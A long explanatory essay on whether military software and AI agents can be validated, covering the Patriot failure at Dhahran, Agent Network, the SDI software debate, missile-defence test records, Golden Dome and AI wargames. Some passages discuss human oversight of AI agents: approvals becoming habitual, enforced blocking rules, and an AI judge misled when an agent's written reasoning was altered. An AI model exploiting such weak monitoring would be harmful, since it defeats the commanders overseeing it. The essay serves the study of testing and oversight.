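After the system had run for about 20 hours, the target fell outside the range gate and the system could no longer track it. The Patriot battery protecting the air base at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived, and it did not fire. The Scud hit a barracks, killing 28 American soldiers and wounding 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

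No number of short trials would have revealed the fault. Three hundred successful interceptions, each within eight hours of a restart, would have supported an estimated failure rate below 1 in 100, yet the system would still have failed every time after a day of continuous running. A single long trial would have exposed the fault, and the Army ran an endurance test after the war.

The Army also received a warning from the field on 11 February, when Israeli data showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50 per cent after about 20 hours and the system would lose the target, but officials did not do the calculation. They released corrected software on 16 February, and five days later they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long. Restarting the computer took about a minute. The corrected software reached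 Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack.

Dhahran is evidence that test results hold only for the conditions of the test, and that users may leave those conditions without noticing. It is weaker evidence that no amount of care could validate such a system, because the fault was simple and a curious engineer could have found it by reading the code. An accurate claim for Patriot would have been that it worked for a stated number of hours after a restart, and crews could have acted on that.

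### What AI agents change

A Patriot computer at least did the same thing each time it received the same inputs after the same number of hours running. AI agents often don't, so their test results are a less reliable guide to how they will behave later. Richard and colleagues took their 240 testing practices from 26 mostly American, British and NATO documents and looked for the assumptions behind each one about the system under test. They found eight, which they group under specifiability, stability, composability and supervisability.

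| Group | What ordinary testing assumes | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into classes, so one example can stand for many | The agent works out new sequences of actions to reach its goal |
| | Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent decides which sources to consult as it works |
| | The set of connected tools and databases is fixed | The set can grow after certification |
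| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from one stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over between runs |
| | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory can alter behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| | The objective is fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Parts behave together much as they did alone | Agents pass one another free-form text that no specification covers |
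| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | The system is opaque, changes in service and works faster than people can follow |

The 3/p rule depends on the assumption about repeated trials. Small error rates also compound over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and any error spoils the result, it will complete a 50-step task only about 61 per cent of the time. Real agents sometimes notice and correct their errors, which improves the odds, but an early mistake can also make later ones more likely. Testers who score only individual steps will therefore learn little about whole missions.

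Two parts of a system can each pass a test that the combination fails. Richard and colleagues, discussing composability, cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt that shows this. An attacker who targeted either of two language models alone got unsafe output less than 3 per cent of the time, but combining the models raised the success rate to 43 per cent. Nobody designed that pair as a command system, so these figures don't apply to command systems.

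One of the paper's scenarios shows how several of these problems could occur together in a headquarters. An agent tracks which units are ready across a theatre of war and proposes new assignments as the situation changes. It proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes moving the main attack force's screening unit an hour before the attack, which would leave that force exposed when it is most vulnerable. A tester using standard methods would put both proposals in the same class, "reassign a unit", and might examine only the first. Hundreds of successful tests of harmless reassignments would then count as evidence that the dangerous one was safe.

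An officer at the headquarters must still approve each proposal. But the number of proposals the officer sees depends on the agent's output, not the size of the staff, and the pressure is greatest when the fighting is heaviest. If nearly all the proposals are sensible, approving them becomes a habit. A high approval rate could then mean either that the agent is very good or that the officer has stopped checking. Richard and colleagues suggest recording which proposals officers reject, and why. Testers could also insert a few proposals they know to be bad and count how many the officer catches.

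According to the paper, the published methods can't support a broad claim such as "this system is reliable in command", but they might support ten narrower ones. For example, testers could show that an agent is fit for one defined role, or that its results vary within a stated range when it repeats a task. They could also judge all the steps an agent took instead of only its final answer, although this is laborious. Using another AI model as the judge saves work but has risks. In research the paper cites, altering an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

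The most promising of the narrower claims is about rules that a separate program enforces before an agent's action takes effect. In the headquarters scenario, such a rule could block any order that moves a screening unit unless a named officer has confirmed that specific move. Engineers can test the blocking program like any other software, whatever the agent does. However, somebody must think of each rule beforehand, and "respect the commander's intent" is much harder to write as a rule than a restriction on moving screening units.

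Some evidence can come only from use, because an agent's memory fills up while it is in service. Richard and colleagues therefore want approval to expire unless it is renewed on the basis of monitoring, and want a named person to be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. They largely did not examine how well people can supervise such a system, because that requires experiments on people. Many of the methods they recommend come from recent preprints and have not been tried in military command, and classified programmes may already have better ones.

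### Agent Network's promise

Agent Network, the American military's system of AI agents, will test these ideas. The Department of War's announcement of 25 June 2026, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says the agents will turn intelligence into options for commanders "within seconds". The department's Chief Digital and AI Office leads the project with three regional commands, covering the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The companies involved include Palantir, which makes Maven, and Lumbra, which supplies software for coordinating agents.

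According to the announcement, the network doesn't select or strike targets autonomously, and commanders stay in charge of every decision. The promised testing, operational evaluation and oversight cover both development and fielding, which is better than a single test before delivery. But the announcement gives no acceptable failure rate, no test conditions and no result that would halt the project. Militaries often keep such details secret, so the department may have them, but outsiders can't judge whether the promise has been kept without them.

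But the department's wider AI strategy, issued in January 2026, lists test and evaluation among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy also set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, said that barriers in testing and other areas "are now treated as operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The strategy describes a method of rapid iteration in which "failure accelerates learning" (Department of War, 2026).

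That method suits software whose failures are easy to notice and do little harm. When a planning tool crashes in an exercise, its makers learn something and little harm is done. When a tool offers a commander a plausible but wrong target, they may learn nothing, because nobody may discover the error, as happens after many air strikes. Hegseth's complaint also has some merit, since a five-year test leaves soldiers with old equipment in the meantime, which also leads to deaths.

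The strategy also calls for arrangements with suppliers that let the military deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. If every new model needed 300 fresh trials, testers would have to run ten a day to finish in that time. They could do this with short, automated tests of the software, but not with field trials that involve a commander's staff. Instead, they would have to argue that most of the evidence from the previous model still applied, but successive models can differ in ways their makers don't fully understand.

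Keeping track of so many agents may be even harder. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites an intelligence security official at the department who does not work on Agent Network. The official said many offices were starting to deploy agents and letting people build their own. Though enthusiastic, the official called monitoring every agent's performance a major challenge and thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

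### Nobody proved airliners safe either

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that this standard would have grounded every airliner. Nobody has shown by testing that flight software fails less than once in a billion hours, yet scheduled air travel is remarkably safe, as Strigini (2025) acknowledged at an engineering workshop. He also recalled that Littlewood began asking in the 1980s how Airbus went from requiring such reliability to claiming it as fact. Engineers also use safety-related electronics even though, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard that covers them, IEC 61508, recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate extreme reliability by testing.

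Airliners build up an enormous record of ordinary use, which most weapons lack. Suppose 1,000 airliners of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year. In ten years they accumulate 30 million hours. If their flight software never fails dangerously in that time, the 3/p rule supports a limit of one failure in 10 million hours. This is 100 times short of one in a billion, but it is strong evidence, and it comes from the conditions in which passengers fly. When an airliner crashes, investigators recover its recorders and other airlines learn from the result. In the Gulf War, by contrast, American commanders chose not to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the devices would shut the system down. The Israelis did attach them, and the U.S. Army learned about the drifting range gate from their data.

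Driverless cars can build up a similar record. If human drivers have roughly one fatal crash in every 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was at least as safe. A large fleet can cover that distance in a few years. Its makers can also start on easy roads in good weather and expand as the evidence comes in. Richard and colleagues consider borrowing this approach for command systems, but see two obstacles. A commander's situation is much harder to specify than a car's operating conditions, which engineers can describe fairly well in terms of weather, speed and type of road. An enemy is also trying to change the commander's situation.

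Nuclear power is a better comparison, because a reactor's emergency shutdown system also waits for an event that may never come. Littlewood and Strigini report that the British requirement for the system at the Sizewell B power station was no more than one failure in 10 million demands, and that the requirement for a later reactor design was 100 times stricter. A military might ask why it can't trust a battle-management system that has never been used in a major war if regulators can trust a shutdown system that has never had to prevent a meltdown.

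But a shutdown system has a much easier job. Its operators can trigger it on purpose and see whether the reactor stops. The physics of the reactor doesn't adapt to defeat it, and if a sensor gives a doubtful reading, the system can shut the reactor down, which is expensive but usually safe. A warship under attack has no safe option, since both firing and holding fire can kill people. Shutdown software can also be very simple, in principle a few lines of code with no operating system. Littlewood and Strigini argue that good design practice can support belief that a program has no faults, even when it can't support a particular failure rate. That kind of confidence is realistic for a small interlock that stops a launcher from firing without two keys, but not for an agent that reads intelligence reports and ranks targets.

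Some military systems do build up a useful record. Drones and short-range air defences are in constant use in current wars, and Maven helped to strike thousands of targets in Iran. If a military records the errors and investigates them properly, the civil approach can work for these systems in the kind of war where they have already been used. It works least well for a system built for one large war, which may run for decades without that war happening.

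The owners of such a system also have little chance to learn from its failures once a war begins. After one crash, a regulator can ground every airliner of the same type before the fault causes another. But if all the interceptors in a fleet share a fault, a mass attack could expose it on every ship within the same hour.

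## Can a national missile shield be trusted before it is used?

A national missile shield would have to work the first time, in a nuclear war that nobody can rehearse. The American computer scientist David Parnas argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) that nobody would therefore ever have good grounds to trust its software. He had just resigned from a Pentagon advisory panel on the subject. His opponents had good answers to the claim that such software could not work, but weaker ones to the claim that nobody could know beforehand whether it would. The United States has since built a small shield with a mixed test record. It is now building a much larger one, Golden Dome, and has disclosed very little about its tests.

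### The task Reagan set

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon responded with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed Star Wars, a research programme on satellites, sensors and weapons that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The weapons were to attack the missiles while their engines burned, then the warheads as they coasted through space, and finally any warheads falling towards their targets.

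The shield's software would have to detect launches, work out where the missiles were heading, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check whether each shot had worked. *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a 1990 master's thesis by Adams, describes an attack with thousands of missiles, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys within about 30 minutes. As an illustration, if 200,000 objects each needed only one decision in that time, the software would have to make about 111 decisions a second. An official study in 1983 estimated that the program would need 10 million lines of code, and some later estimates exceeded 40 million.

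The Pentagon's SDI office asked nine scientists to advise it on the missile shield's computing, at $1,000 a day each. Parnas resigned from the panel on 28 June 1985. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reports that he had helped to develop software for a Navy attack aircraft, was still a Navy consultant, and did not object to weapons research in general.

### Why Parnas thought nobody could trust it

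Programmers can't write software to recognise a target without making assumptions, such as how fast the target accelerates or how a decoy moves. These assumptions determine how often the sensors take readings and which signals the software discards as noise. The Soviet Union could make some of the assumptions wrong on the day of the attack. Parnas expected this to cause subtle but fatal errors.

The programmers would not know the state of their own network either, because the enemy would be destroying and jamming parts of it. Parnas had seen software keep working through component failures only when past experience showed which failures to expect, failures were rare and independent, the computers had spare capacity, and a late answer did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold in a nuclear attack.

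Parnas's next premise was that nobody could test the shield under realistic conditions. Military aircraft software goes through ground tests and then flight tests after even minor changes, and errors still appear in combat. He knew of no large program that had gone into service without extensive realistic testing.

Users normally find the remaining errors, and programmers then fix them. Parnas recalled that the Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and that in Vietnam people wrote debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. In a war lasting half an hour, nobody would have time to find an error, let alone fix it. A hurried fix might also make things worse. Adams cites estimates that an attempt to remove one error has a 5 to 50 per cent chance of introducing another.

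Parnas also argued that a successful test is little evidence of how software will behave in cases that testers did not try. An engineer who loads a beam with one tonne and then with two can predict how it will bend under one and a half, because a small change in the load causes a small change in the bend. In software, a tiny difference in a measured speed can send the program down a different branch, to instructions that no test has reached. As an illustration, a program with 50 independent yes-or-no branches has about 10^15 possible combinations, and a machine that tried a million a second would need 36 years to get through them. Computer chips also have huge numbers of states, but engineers build them largely from copies of small units and can test one unit exhaustively. Programs seldom contain such repetition.

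Parnas considered several possible solutions and rejected them. Better programming methods reduced errors but did not remove the need for field tests, as he had learned from his own Navy project, which was planned to take two to four years and had already lasted about eight. Mathematical proofs had so far covered only programs of fewer than 500 lines. More importantly, a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a reliable specification for an unknown attack. The artificial intelligence of the time relied heavily on rules of thumb copied from human experts, and Parnas doubted that any expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

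### Telephone exchanges and simulated wars

The Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy thought his colleagues were exaggerating what they knew in order to oppose SDI. In a draft *Statement on SDI* (1985), he wrote that no principle of computer science prevents people from writing 10 million or 100 million lines of correct code. This is true, but Parnas's argument didn't depend on such a principle. He was generalising from engineering experience, and he could be right about what engineers can establish even if no theorem limits them.

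McCarthy also objected that nobody could judge how difficult the software would be before the Pentagon had chosen the sensors and weapons. This was a fair criticism of confident estimates of the software's length. But it does not answer Parnas's premise about the enemy, because choosing the American equipment would not reveal what decoys the Soviets would use.

His best evidence was the software that ran AT&T's telephone exchanges. According to his notes, *Computing for SDI* (1985), it worked when the company switched it on, although nobody had tested the whole system from end to end. The software had about 10 million lines according to the notes and almost 50 million according to the later draft. Either way, it shows that a very large program can work without a full test beforehand.

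But telephone engineers knew how callers behaved, could test an exchange with real calls, and could repair it while it was running. A caller who failed to get through could dial again. Few callers were trying to bring down the network, whereas the Soviet armed forces would have spent years looking for ways to defeat a missile shield. The example therefore weakens Parnas's premise about trials, but not his premises about the enemy and repairs during the battle.

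McCarthy proposed using computer-checked proofs and simulated environments harsher than any real attack to find errors that trials might miss. Commander James Offutt, an official in the SDI office, also hoped simulation would help. He told Mohr that Parnas was "probably" right about current programming techniques, but that the programme existed to find better ones.

Proof is the strongest answer to Parnas's point about untested cases, because it can cover every input of a given kind. Proof-checking software is also far more powerful than it was in 1985, so a program's length is now a much weaker objection to proof. But proofs and simulations both start from someone's description of the attack. If that description omits a type of decoy, a program that has been proved to meet its specification and has succeeded in a million simulated wars can still fail against that decoy.

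### Many small shields instead of one

The panel that Parnas had left, later known as the Eastport Study Group, agreed in its report at the end of 1985 that the tightly centralised systems then under consideration would need unmanageable software. It recommended a loosely coordinated system instead, in which groups of satellites would track and attack missiles largely on their own and exchange only limited information. Testers could study one group thoroughly and infer from it the behaviour of many groups. If the enemy destroyed one group, the others could carry on.

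This design addresses two of Parnas's concerns, the size of the program and the loss of components during the battle. It is less efficient, however, because groups that share little information may fire at the same missile. If 100 interceptors each choose one of 100 missiles at random, about 37 missiles will not be targeted, and the defender would need about 460 interceptors to reduce that number to one. Limited coordination would waste fewer shots, but more coordination makes it harder to infer the behaviour of the whole system from one part.

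The inference can also go wrong when seemingly independent parts share something. If every group runs the same software, one unexpected decoy can defeat them all. Shared communications may fail only under a heavy load. Adams describes an American military message network that worked satisfactorily in routine use but slowed down badly in an exercise when operators connected more regional centres, a problem that a test of one centre would not have revealed.

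### Could it work without anyone knowing?

None of Parnas's premises proves that a shield would fail, because good programmers might guess the enemy's decoys correctly and succeed at the first attempt. His premises about the enemy and battle damage make failure more likely, but how much more depends on how well the attacker can surprise the defence. The lack of realistic trials and the gaps between tests support only the conclusion that nobody could have justified confidence in the shield before the war. Parnas sometimes went further and called the goal unattainable, a claim McCarthy was right to resist.

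The narrower conclusion was still enough to defeat Reagan's aim of making nuclear weapons obsolete. A government that could not be sure its shield worked would have to plan for the possibility that it would fail.

Uncertainty does less damage to a more modest aim. McCarthy noted that a shield need not be perfect to deter an attack. If a shield stopped 90 per cent of 10,000 warheads, the remaining 1,000 could still destroy the country, but the attacker could no longer be sure of hitting any particular missile silo. By 1990 the Pentagon had adopted something like this goal. Adams reports that the first phase of the planned system was meant to reduce Soviet planners' confidence in their attack. These planners could not test the American shield either, so its unpredictability would have worked partly in its favour. (Whether a partial shield also tempts someone to strike first is a separate question.)

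McCarthy's point about deterrence is the best of the replies, but it succeeds by replacing the goal that Parnas attacked with a different one. Adams traces much of the dispute to this difference in goals. Parnas took Reagan's speech literally, while Danny Cohen, who chaired the Eastport group, thought any progress towards missile defence would be a major accomplishment.

### Twenty tests of a small shield

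The United States never built Reagan's shield. Its present defence against intercontinental missiles, Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), is meant to stop only a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. Satellites and radars track a missile, a rocket carries a "kill vehicle" into space, and the kill vehicle steers itself into the warhead. The system had 44 interceptors in 2021, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*.

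GMD's early tests failed about as often as they succeeded. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* lists eight successes in the first 17 attempts to intercept a target, while the Pentagon counted nine. They disagreed about a 2006 test in which the interceptor struck the target a glancing blow. A later head of the Pentagon's test office called that result "a hit, but not a kill".

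Three more tests, in 2017, 2019 and December 2023, succeeded. If the 2019 test, which used two interceptors, counts as one, the total is 12 successes in 20 tests by the Pentagon's count, or 11 by its critics'. The target in the 2023 test was an intermediate-range missile with countermeasures, according to The War Zone's *This Is Exactly How The Latest Ballistic Missile Defense Test Worked*. The official list of tests for fiscal 2025 contains only a simulated GMD interception.

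Officials can also cite a more favourable figure, an 82 per cent success rate. It comes from a record that the Missile Defense Agency had published by the end of 2021, which lists 92 successes in 112 attempts since 2001. But this total includes Patriot and other systems that stop shorter-range missiles, so it is weak evidence of how well GMD works.

Twelve successes in 20 tests is a rate of 60 per cent, but with so few tests the true rate could be much higher or lower. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 36 to 81 per cent. A system with a true rate of 36 per cent would achieve 12 or more successes only 2.5 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 81 per cent would achieve 12 or fewer equally rarely. The critics' count gives an interval of 32 to 77 per cent. Even 20 successes in a row would not have ruled out a failure rate of 14 per cent, by the same reasoning as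 the earlier trial-count formula.

A defender can compensate for misses by firing several interceptors at each missile. Suppose, for illustration, that an enemy launches 11 missiles and the United States fires four interceptors at each, which uses all 44. The table shows what would happen if every miss were independent of the others.

| True success rate of one interceptor | Chance of stopping one missile | Chance of stopping all 11 |
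|---|---|---|
| 36% | 83% | 13% |
| 60% | 97% | 75% |
| 81% | 99.9% | 99% |

The same test record is therefore consistent with both a shield that would probably let at least one warhead through and one that would almost certainly stop them all. It is also optimistic to assume that kill vehicles fail independently. If a decoy fools one, it will probably fool the other three, so firing four is hardly better than firing one.

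The test total includes old equipment, so the present GMD system may well have a success rate above 60 per cent. The first ten tests, from 1999 to 2005, used prototypes, and all four tests since 2014 have succeeded. But four successes on their own are compatible with any true rate above about 40 per cent. The evidence will also become less relevant when a new interceptor arrives. Novelly (2026) reported in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* that motor problems had delayed the new interceptor's development by 18 months and that it was still awaiting its design review in August 2026.

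### How realistic were the trials?

The confidence interval applies only to attacks that resemble the tests. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 7* (2016) reports that the tests had not yet covered a wide range of approach angles and speeds, a target not lit by the sun, or several interceptors fired at one target. The 2019 test covered the last of these. An attacker can choose the other conditions, for instance by launching when the warheads will fly through the Earth's shadow. The organisation also warned that computer models were poorly suited to filling such gaps, because there were no live results to check them against.

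The Pentagon's operational test office, known as DOT&E, reviews the trials for the defence secretary and Congress. Its latest public assessment, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, covers fiscal 2025. It states that GMD can defend the country against "a small number" of missiles with simple countermeasures, provided that all the supporting sensors are available. This claim is much narrower and easier to support than the one Reagan wanted to make.

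DOT&E lists the need for more realistic imitations of enemy missiles first among the main challenges. Since 2021 it has reported that adversaries develop new missiles faster than testers can develop targets and models to represent them. This matches Parnas's premise about unknown enemy weapons. The office also wants independent checks on the models, including on whether they represent attacks of realistic size. In December 2024 it rejected the Missile Defense Agency's test plan because the agency had not set aside enough resources for future flight tests. The agency is now revising its approach and plans to test more often.

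DOT&E also accepts Parnas's premise about trials, at least for military systems in general. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that live testing of every combat scenario is "simply not feasible", so simulation has to cover some of them. Yet *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap* (Sherman, 2025) reports that the Missile Defense Agency had withdrawn money from a modelling project by February 2025.

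Combat has provided evidence about regional missile defences that trials could not. American systems operated throughout the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in 2025, and DOT&E says analysing real events has been highly valuable for improving software and choosing new tests. GMD has no comparable record because nobody has fired an intercontinental missile at the United States.

### What did the Golden Dome tests show?

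In January 2025, President Trump ordered a far more ambitious shield to defend the country against every kind of missile from any adversary. The system, called Golden Dome, is meant to combine existing sensors and interceptors with new ones, including interceptors in orbit.

The plan has since become more modest, at least for the next two years. In September 2026 the programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, said the shield would first defend against a "rogue nation" or a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that a first stage, using mostly existing equipment, is due by 2028 and a second, using new technologies, by 2035. Parnas's argument applies less to the first stage, because software can handle a few missiles more easily than thousands. It still applies in part, because a major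 power planning a surprise attack on American leaders would also plan countermeasures.

The programme had held its first two large tests by August 2026, one of them at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in June. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, its vice director, said officials had designed them to "validate software" and new links between sensors and weapons, over greater distances than in any earlier test. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that another aim was to learn how to combine existing systems with new technologies. These are sensible first tests, but showing that a radar's data can reach a distant launcher and produce the right order is mostly verification. Validation would require evidence about how well the software works despite decoys, jamming and damage.

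In November the programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the command and control system had "passed with flying colors" in multiple tests. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) noted that details of the tests were hard to obtain. Officials have not said publicly how many targets the software had to handle, how realistic they were, or what result would have counted as a failure. As with Agent Network, some secrecy may be justified, but outsiders can't judge the claim without these details.

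The orbital interceptors are at an earlier stage. Twelve companies had passed ground tests of components by August, but not all of them had to demonstrate the same components. The Arms Control Association reports that flight tests will begin in 2027. The programme's goal is a first working capability by the summer of 2028, which leaves little time to fix any problems found in the flight tests.

### Who decides when the software takes over?

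Senior military leaders see a key role for AI in the command system, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. Guetlein said in September that people could approve every decision in peacetime, and that the system could move towards "more and more automation" as the threat accelerated.

The case for automation is strong once a large attack begins. An orbital interceptor can reach a missile only while the missile's engines are burning, and only if the satellite is in the right place. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) point out that software might have to match interceptors to hundreds of launches within seconds, with no time for a person to consider each shot. They support Golden Dome, but ask who would decide that the threat had accelerated and what would happen if an enemy learned how to trigger the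 change.

The sliding scale also makes the system harder to test. Crews would gain years of peacetime experience with its supervised form, but in a major attack they would depend on its automated form, which they would have used only in exercises. A good peacetime record would therefore be weak evidence of how the software would perform in such an attack.

Gopalaswamy and Dant searched the contracts awarded so far and found none for developing or testing the rules that would connect sensors to weapons. They may be too pessimistic, since a consortium of nine companies is already working on the command system. But the programme has not published a plan for validating the automated decisions.

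Parnas distrusted AI built from hand-written rules. Today's AI learns from examples instead and can recognise patterns that no expert could describe, so it might well separate warheads from decoys better than older software. But it would need examples of the enemy's wartime decoys, which perhaps nobody outside the enemy's armed forces has seen. Parnas also complained that users of rule-based programs never know when they will fail, and this is still true of much of today's AI.

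### A price that nobody can check

Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares independent estimates for Congress, calculated $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The different periods explain only part of the gap, because the CBO's figure averages $60 billion a year and Guetlein's averages $18.5 billion.

The two estimates also describe different systems. The CBO priced a shield that would fully meet Trump's order, while Guetlein says outsiders misunderstand the design the Pentagon has chosen. He may be right, but the Pentagon refused the CBO's requests for briefings, according to the Arms Control Association. Both estimates could be accurate if the lower one is for a shield against a few missiles and the higher one is for a shield against a major attack. It would then be misleading to quote the lower price for protection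 against a major attack.

Congress has begun to ask for better information. DefenseScoop reports that in November, Senate appropriators proposed an independent cost estimate within 90 days of their bill becoming law. They also objected to the programme's dependence on one-off funding. Guetlein had warned in August that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress gave it priority. Novelly (2026) noted in *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* that a year earlier the Pentagon had forbidden officials to discuss the programme at all.

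### Fewer people to check the tests

On 28 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites several anonymous sources who gave a further reason. They described long-standing tensions between the office and the armed services, and said the final provocation was the office's decision to add Golden Dome to the programmes it oversees, which frustrated senior leaders. Their account is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it publicly.

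After the cuts, the law still requires DOT&E to provide independent oversight of the largest programmes by approving test plans and reporting results. But its list had more than 250 programmes, so the workload rose from fewer than three programmes per staff member to more than five, not counting the loss of contractors. A shield that combines systems from several armed services would be among the hardest programmes to assess.

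It is too early to measure the effect on missile defence. DOT&E lists 22 missile-defence test events in fiscal 2025 and states whether its staff observed each one. They observed three of the 14 held by the end of May and two of the eight held afterwards. The rate did not fall, but it was already low, and both of the later events they observed were computer simulations. They did not observe the June 2025 test in which a new radar tracked an imitation intercontinental missile and GMD simulated an interception.

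## Can simulations and wargames replace real trials?

A simulated interception, like the one GMD carried out in June 2025, is good evidence only if the simulation behaves as real missiles and radars would. Engineers can check this for equipment they have already tested, but not for a war that has not happened. Simulations and wargames of such a war can expose faults in a system but cannot show that it has none.

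### Checking a simulation against real events

To validate a simulation of an air-defence battery, engineers start with measured values, such as the radar's detection range and how sharply the interceptor can turn. They then simulate a live shot that they did not use to set those values and compare the simulated result with the real one. They need a separate shot because they could adjust the simulation until it reproduced results they already knew. If the real interceptor passed 4 metres from its target and the simulated one passes at 3 metres, the engineers have some reason to trust the simulation for shots of that kind. They repeat the comparison at other heights and speeds and in other weather.

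Engineers can validate many parts of a simulation of a major war, such as a radar's range and an interceptor's flight, by comparing them with real-world data. But they have no record of a nuclear war to compare with the whole simulation.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, call the lack of such data the great challenge for wargames. They suggest comparing a game's players with mathematically optimal play, human players, or historical crises, but concede that none of these fully solves the problem.

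Historical crises are especially problematic as tests of AI players, because the models' training data includes accounts of them. When League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames with AI players, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that simply reproduces history will match the historical record perfectly, but the match is no evidence of how it would act in a new war.

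### A million runs of the same mistake

Running a simulation more times makes its answer more precise, but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose a battery must stop five missiles by firing one interceptor at each. Engineers assume that each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of hitting, but a new decoy has cut the real chance to 70 per cent. If the shots are independent, the chance of stopping all five is about 59 per cent in the simulation (0.9⁵) and about 17 per cent in reality (0.7⁵).

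The simulation estimates the chance by counting successes. If P is the simulated chance of success and n is the number of runs, the typical sampling error is:

√(P(1 − P) / n)

| Runs | Sampling error (95 per cent margin) | Error from the wrong assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 percentage points | 42 percentage points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | 42 |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.1 | 42 |

After a million runs, the engineers could report 59.0 per cent with great confidence and still be wrong by 42 percentage points. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale. A second team with its own software would get the same wrong answer if it used the same interceptor figure.

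Engineers can do better by varying the assumption. If they know only that the chance of hitting each missile is between 50 and 95 per cent, the chance of stopping all five is between 3 and 77 per cent. That range is too wide to reassure a commander, but engineers can see from it that they need to measure the hit chance in a live trial. This method can't show the effect of assumptions that nobody thinks to vary.

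### Equipment, people and language models

An engineering simulation calculates how equipment moves, detects targets and hits them. Its results can be wrong if the physics or the simulated enemy is unrealistic. In a human wargame, people play the commanders, and rules or umpires decide what their moves achieve. The results depend heavily on who is playing. Researchers have recently begun to use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as players. The results then depend on which model plays, how the researchers word the instructions and what counts as winning.

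An engineering simulation can be useful even when it leaves out a lot. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army prototype that copies a small unit's plan from the map software troops already use into a simulator with realistic terrain, so the unit's leader can watch a simulation of the mission before it begins. The first version covers squads of about ten soldiers in a mock village at a Californian training centre. It includes no vehicles, artillery or aircraft, and a simulated squad can't send scouts ahead or fly a drone. Corbett suggests a leader could still use it to estimate how long a march will take, but it would be a poor guide to casualties against an enemy with drones.

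### RAND's game of thinking machines

In 2020 the American research organisation RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a report based on a wargame with human players. In the game's future scenario, China dominated East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to counterbalance it, and every side had AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

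An article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the game move by move. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system, but this had little effect because the carrier was old-fashioned and barely needed the system. American and Japanese warships then held an exercise with their missile defences in fully automatic mode, and China only watched.

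China's AI next sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. China then declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

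Before the game, Wong's team had wondered whether robots might fight only each other without anyone caring much. In the game, she said, the first human deaths "really raised the temperature". RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The move-by-move account more strongly supports two other causes, which the Sasakawa article also identifies. One side could not understand what the other's AI was trying to do, and players readily attacked unmanned ships and aircraft because nobody was aboard.

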